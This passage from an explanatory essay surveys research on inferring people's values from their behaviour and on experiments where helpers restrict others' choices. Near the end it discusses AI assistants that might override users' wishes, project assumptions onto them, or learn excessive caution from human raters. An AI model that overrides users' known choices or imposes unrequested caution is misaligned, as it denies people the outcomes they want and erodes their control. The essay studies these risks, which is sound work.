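- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and she always picks the worst option.

A believable account of a person is probably longer, because it has to record how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the believable account is longer but do not prove it. The whole result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is very short.

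They also show that simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Reversing every value in a believable pair, and having the planner reverse them back before it decides, produces the same behaviour from a program that is only slightly longer. In the first student's case, evenings out would be worth −4 to her and passing −10. She would discount the exam to −3 and then pick the option that looked worse, the evening out. An assistant that accepted this explanation would work against everything she wants.

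Designers would reject this explanation only because of what they already know about people, since neither the student's behaviour nor the explanation's simplicity rules it out. The choice between the two ordinary explanations of her behaviour also depends on such background knowledge. Suppose the assistant asks about an evening a month away, when both the evening and the exam lie in the future. If the first student multiplies the value of both by 0.3, she compares 1.2 with 3 and plans to revise, while the second student still plans to go out. Their answers distinguish the two explanations only if what an evening is worth to the student doesn't depend on when she is asked. Someone who loves doing things on impulse might also plan to revise and then go out, without making any mistake.

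### Which assumptions are available

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring values is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they include judgments about what counts as a reasonable way to decide. One such assumption is that the 0.3 is the student's mistake rather than a measure of how much she cares about the future.

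It is less clear how far people agree when they interpret behaviour. The paper cites studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a choice problem and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. An assistant that copies human assumptions would have to choose whose to copy, and would copy their mistakes too.

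Another approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand but decides to call, which means that she stays in and they compare cards. She might call because she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and has judged from his confident manner that his hand is stronger. An observer that could see her reasoning could check whether she was calculating odds or judging Bob's manner. But the observer would need to know what the steps in her reasoning stand for, which is much harder with a brain than with a labelled computer program.

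In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulations to study how accurate the assumptions have to be. They simulated people because nobody can check an inference against a real person's reward function. They gave them biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events, then measured how much probability an observer gave to the simulated people's true values after watching them act.

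When a person had a systematic bias, an observer that assumed noisy rationality could do worse than one that ignored her behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. Assuming the right kind of bias helped in many cases, even when the observer got its strength wrong. Assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness was also better than assuming none. So recognising that the student discounts the future may matter more than knowing that the figure is 0.3. This supports the view that usable assumptions can be found, although the researchers chose the biases in these simulations and so knew which kinds to look for.

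The study also found that biased people can reveal more about their values than rational ones, if the observer understands the bias. In a driving simulation, the observer had to work out which of four sets of preferences a driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead sometimes swerved off the road to overtake, depending on how much speed mattered, and this behaviour revealed about half of the information the observer lacked. The same can happen in the student example if the observer already knows that passing is worth somewhere between 10 and 20. A student who doesn't discount will nearly always revise, wherever the value falls in that range. One who discounts by 0.3 tends to revise only if passing is worth more than about 13, so her choices narrow the range.

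### How large the resulting error can be

If an assistant's model of people is only slightly wrong, its estimate of their values might be only slightly wrong too, or it might be wildly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one theorem in each direction. They use this notation:

- θ* is the person's true values, written as a list of numbers.
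- π*(a | s; θ) is the probability that she takes action a in situation s if her values are θ.
- π̃(a | s; θ) is the probability that the observer's model gives to the same action.
- θ̃ is the observer's estimate, the θ that makes her recorded actions most likely according to π̃.
- D_KL(π* ‖ π̃) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π*/π̃) over the actions she really takes. It is zero when the model matches her behaviour exactly.

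The pessimistic theorem covers problems in which actions vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any set of recorded actions and any small number ε, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than ε in every situation. Each recorded action was the most likely one for that person, yet the observer gets their values very wrong. According to the paper, the squared error ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² is more than half the largest squared distance between any two possible values. That can't be right when the estimate falls in the middle of the range, because the argument then guarantees at most a quarter of that distance, but the error is enormous either way.

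The proof constructs a person who is strangely attracted to tiny intervals around the actions the observer recorded. The intervals are so narrow that they barely change her overall behaviour. In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Someone with θ near 0 normally prefers low numbers, and someone with θ near 1 prefers high ones. This person has θ near 0 but is also powerfully attracted to a tiny interval next to 1. The observer sees her pick 1 and concludes that θ is about 1. The paper acknowledges that real people are unlikely to have quirks that line up with the data like this.

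The optimistic theorem adds a condition that excludes such people. It requires both π* and π̃ to be strongly log-concave in θ. This means that, for any action, a graph of its log probability against θ curves downward everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c > 0. In that case

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E_s[D_KL(π*(· | s; θ*) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ*))]

The average on the left is over the datasets the person might produce, and the average on the right is over the situations she actually encounters. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the expected squared error.

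With plenty of data, the observer's estimate θ̃ sits at the peak of a curve, and log-concavity means that moving from there to the true values θ* lowers the curve by at least (c/2)·‖θ̃ − θ*‖². This drop can't be larger than the divergence, because no setting of the wrong model can explain her behaviour better than the truth does.

The condition fails when an action suits both low and high values of θ but not those in between. In the paper's counterexample, a traveller in a small grid does best to go up when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not when it is around 5. Seeing her go up is therefore evidence that θ lies in one of two separate ranges.

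The student example satisfies the condition if passing is worth between 0 and 10. Suppose the observer assumes that the student does not discount the future, but she actually gives it 0.95 of its worth. The observer then estimates that passing is worth 9.5 when it is really worth 10. The squared error is 0.25 and the theorem's limit is about 0.35, which is a useful guarantee. If she gives the future only 0.3 of its worth, the squared error is 49 and the limit is more than 3,000. The theorem still holds, but this limit is useless because no estimate in this range could have a squared error above 100. The guarantee is useful when the observer's errors about people are small, but overlooking short-sightedness is often not a small error.

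The theorem has two other restrictions. Hong and colleagues assume that an observer with the right model of her could identify her values uniquely from the data. This sets aside the problem, raised by Armstrong and Mindermann, of getting a model that is even roughly right. The theorem also limits only the error in the inferred values. The resulting harm can still be large, because in some environments a small disagreement about values leads to a large difference in outcomes.

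The experiments are consistent with the optimistic theorem. In three small grid worlds, simulated travellers could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a riskier route to a goal worth 3. They were short-sighted, or overconfident about where their moves would take them, to varying degrees. In Lunar Lander, a simple video game, the observer inferred where simulated players were trying to land while they misjudged the engines or were still learning the game. In each case, the inferred values tended to be more accurate when the assumed behaviour was closer to the actual behaviour.

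The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually shifted the observer's model from near-perfect play toward this imitation, the observer's estimate of the landing site improved. This is encouraging, but the "value" was a single number that the experimenters had set, and each step moved the model straight toward the right answer, whereas developers improving a model of real people don't know which direction is right.

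### Options the person never considered

An observer also has to make an assumption about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that thinks she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, if the student didn't know that the library was open late, an assistant might conclude that she had considered studying there and decided against it.

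To measure the effect, the researchers simulated people demonstrating routes across four grids that contained lava. Each person chose the best of the routes she knew, and the robot interpreted her choice using a different list of routes. For each kind of mismatch, the researchers generated 24 random cases and measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did than it would have with the correct list.

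| Where the best route was | How the lists differed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Each had routes the other lacked | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | The robot's list included all of hers | 0.228 |
| Only on the robot's list | Each had routes the other lacked | 2.059 |

The last average is so high because of a few disasters, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. Median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, so the typical case did no harm. The disasters happen when the person has only bad routes to choose from and picks the least bad, which is also the worst route on the robot's list. The robot assumes she turned down the shorter and safer routes on that list, so it infers that she prefers long routes through lava, the opposite of what she wants.

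Freedman and colleagues also prove that some mismatches do no harm on average. Suppose she would pick the same route from either list, and swapping her list with the robot's would give an equally likely pair. Then for each mismatch that does harm, the swapped one helps by the same amount, so the expected regret is zero. In the simulations, when the best route was on both lists, average regret was 0.04 if the robot's list was too short and −0.04 if it was too long.

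The paper suggests that a robot should lean toward assuming that a person had many options, since this makes the disastrous kind of mismatch less likely. This advice resembles the finding that missing features do more damage than extra ones, but it is less safe. Assuming a long list of options still did some harm when the best route was one the person couldn't take, and the peanut robot went wrong because it assumed too many options. The test lists were also random, so they don't show how often each kind of mismatch occurs in real life. In a separate test with a more realistic bias, where the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, regret was 0.666.

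### Whether she is trying to teach

People who know that an assistant is learning from them may act differently in order to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's proposed remedy for stubborn robots relies on this, since their robot interprets a person's actions as deliberate signals. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when that interpretation is wrong.

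Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person take the pavement. Someone who is just going somewhere might take the pavement half the time even if the grass is allowed, so a robot that reads her behaviour literally and starts with even odds should be two-thirds sure that the grass is forbidden. But someone teaching the robot that the grass is allowed would have walked on it, so a robot that assumes she is teaching will be certain that the grass is forbidden. If she was just going somewhere, her choice justifies only two-thirds confidence.

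Milli and Dragan prove that a robot does at least as well when it takes a teacher's behaviour literally as when it mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher. The proof covers any game in which the person and the robot share a payoff. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for an ordinary person, so it does at least as well with her as a robot that assumes she is teaching would. A teacher adapts her behaviour to help the literal robot, so that robot does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person.

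They then tested this on data from 60 people who had moved through grids of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a penalty of two points, so the robot had eight possible sets of rules to choose between. In half of the experiment, people were asked simply to score points. In the other half, they were told that a learner would watch their moves and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's score. As the theorem predicts, the literal robot identified the rules more accurately from people who were teaching than the other robot did from people who weren't. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did at least as well as the other robot when both learned from people who were teaching, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

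One reason is that people teach in different ways. The teacher model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching condition. When the researchers simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. This explains only part of the gap, so people must also depart from the model in unidentified ways. For now, this is a reason to be wary of assistants that read a hidden message into everything a user does.

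Milli and Dragan also show that a model that predicts people's behaviour better can be worse for inferring what they value. Their numerical example can be retold with nine students. Three care little about an exam, and two of them go out while one studies with friends. Six care a lot, and two of them study with friends while four stay in alone. One model correctly predicts that a third of each group studies with friends. Another wrongly predicts that a third of the first group and two-thirds of the second do. Suppose an observer wrongly assumes that the two groups are equally common, and sees a student studying with friends. With the accurate model, the observer infers a 50% chance that she cares a lot. With the inaccurate model, it infers 67%, which is correct because two of the three students who study with friends care a lot.

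The worse model does better here because its error cancels the one caused by the observer's false belief that the groups are the same size. With the right group sizes, the accurate model would also give 67%. The optimistic theorem still holds, because it limits how large the error can be but doesn't guarantee that every improvement in the model reduces it. Developers who correct one assumption about people can therefore make an assistant's inferences worse if the others are still wrong.

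### People who are still finding out what they like

The methods described so far assume that a person knows her own values. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an assistant that helps someone who is still discovering them. In each of 50 rounds, the person asks for one of four options, each of which gives a reward of 1 with a fixed, unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The assistant sees her request but may pick a different option. She then sees which option it picked and the reward. The assistant never sees the rewards, so it has to infer them from what she asks for next.

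The researchers simulated people who followed five different learning rules, and trained a separate assistant for each rule. They also trained an assistant for someone who already knows which option is best but occasionally slips, the usual assumption of noisy rationality. The table gives the change in the person's total payoff compared with having no assistant. Always choosing the best option would earn about 40.

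| How the person learns | Assistant assumes the right rule | Assistant assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option that paid and leaves one that didn't | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might still turn out to be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
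| Follows a nearly optimal rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four cases out of five, an assistant that assumed the person already knew what she liked left her worse off than having no assistant. Even the right assumption slightly harmed the nearly optimal learner, because the training was imperfect and there was little left to improve. Assuming the wrong learning rule could also do harm. The person in the first row gained only from the assistant built for her rule and lost with all the others. But that assistant helped everyone except the nearly optimal learner, so a single rough assumption was often good enough.

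Chan and colleagues also prove that an assistant can make a permanent mistake if it assumes a person already knows what she likes when she is still learning. Suppose she tries a new restaurant once, has a bad meal by chance and goes back to her old one. The assistant sees that she nearly always asks for the old one, so it books that one every time. She never learns that the new one is usually better, and each booking adds to the assistant's evidence that she prefers the old one. A better assistant would sometimes send her to the new restaurant, but less often as time passes. The paper proves that this works as long as she most often asks for whichever option has been best on average so far.

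How well a person learned alone was a poor predictor of how easy she was to help. The person in the second row abandons a good option after a single disappointment, so she never settles on the best one. But the assistant can always tell from her next request whether the last option gave a reward, and that is all the information it needs. In theory the pair can do as well as the best possible learner, and in the simulations they came close.

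No real people took part, and real users don't follow any of these rules exactly. Sending someone to a restaurant she didn't ask for is also paternalistic, and the model includes that only through its effect on her total payoff.

### Testing eight models of people in one game

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest comparison of such assumptions, using an assistance game built in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant watches and tries to help. There are about 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct block earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point.

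The researchers tried eight simulated people as practice partners for training the game's assistant. Two were near-rational builders that had learned to finish houses efficiently, one with some added randomness to approximate noisy rationality. Three imitated recordings of five real people, who had built 18 houses between them, half with a human helper. The last three combined this imitation with planning, a method called piKL. The table compares both near-rational models with the best imitation model and the best piKL model. Prediction error is higher when a model assigned lower probability to the moves of real people building alone.

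| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-rational, with randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
| Near-rational, with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one assistant with each simulated person and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with near-rational builders did worst. Those trained with piKL did best, both in how much of the house got built and in how few moves the simulated person had to make. Pure imitation predicted individual moves slightly better than piKL, but its small mistakes accumulated and it built much more slowly than real people. Predicting individual moves more accurately therefore did not make a model better to train with, which fits Milli and Dragan's warning.

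Sixteen people later built houses alone and with each of three partners: the piKL-trained assistant, an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and a human expert. They needed significantly fewer moves with the piKL-trained assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Several were impressed that when they removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant inferred the mistake and removed the others.

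This is good evidence that a realistic model of people makes a better assistant, at least in a game. But the comparison between the eight models took place in simulation, since real people tried only one of the eight assistants. The participants could also see the plan, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted, and they could quickly undo a wrong block. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chat assistants in a similar way, with a language model playing the user. Such an assistant would learn to help the kind of person the language model imitates, and would pick up any assumptions about human rationality built into that imitation.

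## Experiments on people who choose for others

Nobody can infer a person's wants from her behaviour without some prior understanding of people. Human helpers develop this understanding over a lifetime, so they might do well when they make a simple decision for another adult. Economists have tested this by letting volunteers decide which options a stranger may choose from. The best of these experiments record what the helper did, what the helper thought the stranger would choose, and what people in the stranger's position chose.

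Suppose a friend, rather than an assistant, answers the calendar user's messages and declines the farewell dinner for her. He may have misjudged what she wants. He may know that she wants to go but override her because he thinks rest will do her more good. Or he may believe in early nights as an ideal and hold her to it too. All three lead to the same refusal, but only the first is a mistake about what she wants, and it is the only one he would be sure to correct once she told him.

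### Removing options from another person's menu

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, report the most detailed of these experiments, which they ran with 303 "choice architects" at a laboratory in Cologne. Each choice architect decided which options a later participant, the "chooser", could have. An option was a pair of payments, one on the day of the experiment and one six months later, and taking more money at once always meant getting less in total. One of the four main menus looked like this:

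| Option | Today | In six months | Choice architects who removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | 5.3% |
| Middle | €2 | €9 | 14.5% |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 | 31.4% |

The choice architect had to leave at least one option on the menu. She could also write to the chooser or mark any option with a warning, so she didn't have to remove anything to express an opinion. Her pay didn't depend on what she decided for him. The chooser ranked all three options without knowing which were available, and received the available option he had ranked highest. Removing an option could therefore only change what he got, not save him effort or spare him temptation.

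Across the four menus, choice architects removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time and the most patient one 5.1% of the time. About 45% only ever set a minimum level of patience, while 38% never removed an option. The removal rate rose by 2.9 percentage points for each extra euro the chooser would forfeit in total by taking an option.

Helpers who removed options said in 65% of cases that the smaller menu was better for the chooser. In 26% of cases they said it was worse. Those removals were not made for the chooser's sake, so the removal rates somewhat overstate how often people intervened out of altruism.

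Economists often justify this kind of restriction by present bias, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. If the choice architects were worried about present bias, they should have intervened less when the researchers delayed both payments by a week, because neither payment was then immediate. They expected choosers to be more patient under the delay but removed impatient options at least as often, so they seem to have disapproved of impatience itself.

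Another possibility is that people enjoy exercising control or get bored doing nothing. To test this, the researchers replaced the later payment with a second currency, paid on the same day, whose exchange rate only the chooser knew. The arithmetic was the same, but choosing one currency over the other did not suggest weakness. The share of decisions in which a choice architect removed an option and called this helpful fell from 26.0% to 11.7%.

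### Projecting mistakes or projecting ideals

A choice architect who knows little about the chooser may rely on what she knows about herself. If she tends to take the early money and wishes she didn't, she may project her mistakes, assuming that he has the same weakness and removing the early option to protect him. If she saves carefully and thinks this is right, she may project her ideals, removing the same option because she assumes that he shares her standard or ought to.

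Ambuehl and colleagues separate the two with a simple model. On a scale where higher numbers mean more patience, let c be what the chooser would pick and u what the choice architect thinks would be best for him. His mistake, in her eyes, is m = u − c. She has her own ideal u_A and her own mistake m_A, and what she picks for herself is

c_A = u_A − m_A

The model assumes that people who choose more patiently for themselves tend to have higher ideals and make smaller mistakes. If helpers project their own mistakes onto others, the impatient ones will expect large mistakes and impose the strictest limits. The patient ones will be strictest if helpers project their ideals instead. A helper who relied only on accurate information about the population would impose the same limits regardless of her own habits.

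The researchers measured each choice architect's own patience online, three to six days before the laboratory session. They varied the delay in the online task and the amounts of money in the menus to make it hard to copy answers between the two tasks.

More patient people imposed stricter limits. Among the 179 who removed options at least once and had answered the online questions consistently, the most patient allowed the chooser about €1.04 less early money than the least patient, a fifth of the largest difference the design allowed. The gap was about €1.66 in a separate task where everyone had to pick a single option for the chooser, and it was about the same size whether or not the analysis included the people who never removed anything. So the people who never removed options had similar opinions to the others about what was good for the chooser, and differed mainly in their willingness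 to act on them.

The same pattern appeared in opinions about real policies. Smokers in the German sample gave less support than non-smokers to a higher tobacco tax in Switzerland, which they wouldn't have to pay. Frequent binge drinkers also gave less support to a higher alcohol tax there. If people projected their own mistakes onto others, frequent binge drinkers would have supported the alcohol tax more than other people did.

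This evidence shows which kind of projection is stronger on balance. Some people may still project their mistakes, and the test would mislead if people with high ideals also tended to make much larger mistakes. A distinction within "projecting ideals" matters more for AI systems. A helper may believe that the chooser shares the helper's standard, which can be false, or judge that the chooser ought to share it, which no fact about the chooser's wants would refute. The correlation with the helper's own patience could arise from either, so the researchers also had to ask the helpers what they believed.

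### What the helpers got wrong

Each choice architect predicted what ten earlier participants had picked from each full menu and could earn money for accuracy. The least patient architects predicted that people would take about €1.27 more early money than the most patient predicted. They were all predicting the choices of the same population, so many must have been wrong. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others choose as they do.

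On average, the predictions were also too pessimistic about patience:

| Option | Predicted share of people choosing it | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Most patient | 56% | 78% |
| Middle | 25% | 14% |
| Least patient | 19% | 8% |

Some of this gap may come from the method, since people who are unsure tend to spread their predictions evenly over the options. Still, the errors had consequences. Choice architects who restricted menus thought their limits would force 9.5% of choosers to be more patient, but the true figure was 5.6%. So most of their restrictions removed options the chooser would not have picked anyway.

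The most patient quarter of participants were the most likely to make the more harmful error, underestimating how many people they were constraining. 29.5% of them did so, compared with 9.0% of the least patient quarter. The most patient participants set stricter limits because they thought most people were about as patient as they were and would hardly notice the limits.

When Ambuehl and colleagues analysed personal patience together with predictions of what others would choose, the predictions were more strongly related to the limits people set. After a correction for measurement error, personal patience had no clear separate effect. This suggests that a good deal of what looks like imposing one's ideals is misjudgment. The analysis doesn't settle how much, because predicting what someone will choose is not the same as believing it is good for them.

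Better information about the chooser was of limited help. In one condition, the choice architect learned whether the chooser called himself patient or impatient, and whether he was happy with this or often regretted it. She allowed an impatient chooser about 31 cents less early money if he regretted his decisions than if he was content, which suggests that she cared about his view of his behaviour. But neither these descriptions nor figures showing what other people had actually chosen weakened the false consensus effect or the link between her patience and the limits she set.

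A helper's own preferences are decent evidence about people who resemble her, so projection isn't always an error. In *Far from free*, Brütt and Ernst (2025) repeated the Cologne experiment with 600 people representative of the US population. Each helper named the four traits most central to her identity, such as religion or political affiliation. She then decided for one person from the tenth of choosers most similar to her on those traits, and for one from the least similar tenth. Patient helpers correctly expected more patience from the similar person, and they adjusted between the two by about the right amount.

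The helpers restricted both people equally often, but on a different basis for each. The table shows how much less early money, in pounds, a helper at the top of the ranking on each measure allowed than one at the bottom, holding the other measure constant.

| | Similar person | Dissimilar person |
|---|---|---|
| Helper expects more patience from the person | 0.88 less | 0.44 less |
| Helper is more patient herself | 0.08 more | 0.16 less |

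In both cases, the helper's beliefs about the other person mattered more than her own preferences. Her own preferences had some influence only when the person was unlike her. Brütt and Ernst had not planned this analysis before collecting the data, so it needs repeating. Their American helpers also removed the most patient option about a quarter of the time, which hardly anyone did in Cologne, so enforcing patience may be typical of German students rather than of people in general.

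### When the helper knows what the person wants

The most direct way to remove misjudgment is to tell the helper what the other person wants. Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, did this in the second of two experiments (samples of 300 and 600). The other person could take €15 for certain or enter a lottery with an 80% chance of €20 and otherwise nothing. The helper could leave the choice to the other person or impose one of the options.

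In the second experiment, 22% of helpers imposed an option when the person knew nothing about the odds, compared with about 8% when he knew them exactly. Helpers therefore care whether someone understands the choice. Grossmann then told helpers which option an uninformed person would have picked if he had known the odds. They could now give him that option, but 412 of the 600 still let him choose without knowing the odds.

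The other 188 imposed an option. They were about 25 percentage points more likely to impose the safe payment if he preferred it. Their own preference for the safe payment made a difference of about 13 points, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the effect of his preference.

The most surprising result is that some helpers chose the safe payment for another person even though both of them preferred the lottery. Of the 23 helpers in this position, 12 imposed the lottery and 11 imposed the safe payment. These 11 knew the other person's preference, so they had not misjudged it, and they shared it, so they were not projecting their own taste. By comparison, when both preferred the safe payment, 43 of 54 helpers imposed it.

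Grossmann's explanation is that some options seem right for other people regardless of the helper's own preferences, perhaps because a helper who imposes a lottery will feel responsible if it pays nothing. This qualifies the projection account, though a defender could reply that these helpers held prudence as an ideal but didn't live up to it. The groups were small and the analysis was exploratory, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

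Grossmann also estimates how much weight helpers give to their own preferences. In the model, the worth of option z to the helper is

W(z) = φ · U(z) + (1 − φ) · V(z)

U(z) is 1 if the helper prefers z and 0 otherwise, V(z) is the same for the other person, and φ is the weight on the helper's own preference. The data put φ at about one third. Suppose a helper with this weight thinks there is a probability π that the person shares her favourite. She will impose her favourite if

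1/3 + (2/3)π > (2/3)(1 − π)

which holds whenever π is above one quarter. So she needs to be more than 75% sure that he wants the other option before she will choose it for him. False consensus makes this worse, because it raises her estimate that he agrees with her. If she knows for certain that he disagrees, the model predicts that she will give him what he wants, and it has to treat departures from this as noise.

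A much larger study suggests that overriding a known wish is fairly common. In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) recruited 8,004 Americans for one experiment and 6,033 for another. Each participant decided for a worker who would receive either $4 for certain or an even chance of $10 or nothing. The worker was mistaken about the odds and was about to pick the lottery, but would have preferred the $4 if they had known the correct odds. The researchers told the participants all of this.

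In one condition of the second experiment, the helper had to assign the worker one of the two payments. About 70% of helpers assigned the $4, and 30% assigned the lottery even though they knew the worker would not want it. Some of the 30% may have misread the instructions. Others may have noticed that the lottery pays $5 on average and judged it the better deal. Helpers who liked taking risks were the least likely to assign the $4, which suggests personal taste played some part.

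### Relatives, gifts and judgments of competence

The people in these experiments were strangers, but people also misjudge the wishes of those they know well. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which relatives and other surrogates predicted which treatments a patient would want in hypothetical illnesses. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed their wishes with them beforehand. These are errors of estimation, since the surrogates were trying to report what the patient wanted rather than impose their own preferences.

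Gift-givers can misjudge what recipients value even when they know what the recipients asked for. In *Give Them What They Want* (2011), Gino and Flynn found that people appreciated gifts they had requested more than gifts they hadn't, while givers expected them to appreciate both equally. The givers thought an unrequested gift would seem more thoughtful than it did. An assistant that tries to improve on a clear instruction in order to delight the user risks the same mistake.

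Schroeder, Waytz and Epley (2017), in *Endorsing Help for Others That You Oppose for Yourself*, studied why people support paternalism. Across nine experiments, people thought that restrictive help, such as banning certain foods, worked better for those who seemed less mentally capable. They also tended to think themselves more capable than others, and so rated restrictive help as more effective for other people than for themselves. Here people misjudge others' competence rather than their wants, much like an assistant that stops consulting its user because it overestimates how often she errs.

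### When people choose badly by their own lights

Overriding someone's choice is sometimes right. The worker in *Free to Fail?* was about to receive a payment they would have rejected had they known the right odds. In another condition, the helper could prevent this by taking the choice away and assigning the $4. Only 30% to 35% of helpers did so across the two experiments. The rest left the worker free to choose, which led to a worse outcome by the worker's own standard.

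When helpers could instead correct the worker's information and leave the choice open, between 82% and 88% did so. The share was similar whether the worker had miscalculated the odds or been given false ones. For *Paternalism Across the World*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues later surveyed about 60,000 people in 58 countries and found the same overall preference for giving information over restricting choice, although its strength varied widely between and within countries.

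No American faced all three conditions, so Bartling and colleagues estimate how common each type is by comparing the shares. About 69.8% thought the $4 was better for the worker, but 35.4% were willing to impose it. The difference, 34.4%, must have held back for some other reason, presumably respect for the worker's freedom.

| What the helper thinks is better for the worker | Would inform | Would restrict | Estimated share |
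|---|---|---|---|
| The $4, as the worker would | Yes | Yes | 35.4% |
| The $4, but freedom matters more | Yes | No | 34.4% |
| The lottery | No | No | 17.5% |
| The lottery, but an informed choice matters more | Yes | No | 12.7% |

The estimate assumes that nobody acts against both their view of the worker's welfare and their view of the worker's freedom, but careless respondents may well do so. If the estimate is roughly right, some people refuse to intervene because they respect the worker's choice, and others because they disagree with the worker about what is good. The two groups behave the same way when restriction is the only way to intervene.

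When ignorance causes the mistake, giving the person the facts is usually the better remedy, because the helper doesn't need to know what the person wants. But helpers don't always inform people honestly. When helpers in Grossmann's experiment could decide what the person learned, about 80% gave him the odds. They were 13 percentage points less likely to do so if they expected his ignorance to push him toward the option they preferred. Helpers who also imposed an option were 30 points less likely to give him the odds.

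Information does little to prevent mistakes that people make even when they are informed. A student who goes out before exams and regrets it already knows when the exam is. In the Cologne menu, someone who takes the least patient option instead of the most patient one gains €4 today and gives up €13 six months later. A person who urgently needs the money might have good reason to do that, but most people would do better to borrow it.

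The argument for paternalism is strongest when people may regret their choices, but this is also when a helper is most likely to misjudge what they want. A student who goes out instead of studying and regrets it behaves just like one who doesn't mind failing. Some of the Cologne choosers said they often regretted their impatience, and that kind of evidence could tell the two students apart. Ambuehl and colleagues take no position on whether the restrictions did any good. They note that removing an option that is bad for nearly everyone could prevent accidents, but that people in other experiments were willing to pay to keep control of their own decisions.

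### What could carry over to AI systems

The exact rates in these experiments are of little use for predicting how AI systems behave, because the helpers were people, mostly deciding once for a stranger, with a few euros or dollars at stake. Their errors are relevant to AI only where the cause could also exist in a machine.

AI systems could plausibly show false consensus too. A helper that lacks information about a person has to assume something, and people assume that others are like themselves. An AI system might assume that a user is like the average person in its training data, or shares the tastes of the people who rated its answers. It would then serve users who fit that assumption and misjudge those who don't, and like the most patient choice architects, it might not realise how many people it was constraining. Direct tests are needed to find out whether language models make this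 error when they predict people's choices.

The forced-choice result probably applies to AI assistants too, since it depends on the task as well as on the helper. When people had to choose for others, even those who never restricted anyone picked options that matched their own ideals. An assistant also has to choose when it books a table or answers an invitation. If its model of what users value is skewed, a general policy of respecting their choices will not protect them in the many small decisions they never see.

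AI systems could learn the preference for safe options through training. If human raters think they should choose cautiously for someone else, even when that person would rather take the risk, a model trained on their ratings may learn to do the same. No experiment described here tests this. A model's learned caution would be hard to notice, because the raters who checked its behaviour would tend to approve of it.

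Much of the restraint in these experiments, on the other hand, comes from human motives. In *Groups are more Libertarian than Individuals* (Doerrenberg, Feldhaus and colleagues, 2023), 303 people made similar decisions about others' options, either alone or in pairs. Individuals intervened 51% of the time and pairs only 26%. The difference didn't come from discussion, since the first proposal in each pair's chat already contained fewer interventions than people made alone. In a further experiment, people also intervened less when they had to announce their decisions to others in the session. They seem to have been reluctant to be seen interfering. Two AI systems checking each other's decisions would not necessarily share that reluctance, so adding a second system might not halve interventions as adding a second person did.

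Roughly one third of Americans thought the $4 was better for the worker but would not impose it. Their reason for holding back didn't depend on estimating anything. An AI system will have such a reason only if its developers build one in, as some try to do with rules on paternalism. Without one, a system that misjudged people as often as these helpers did would probably act on its misjudgments more often.

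## Tests of how well language models read minds

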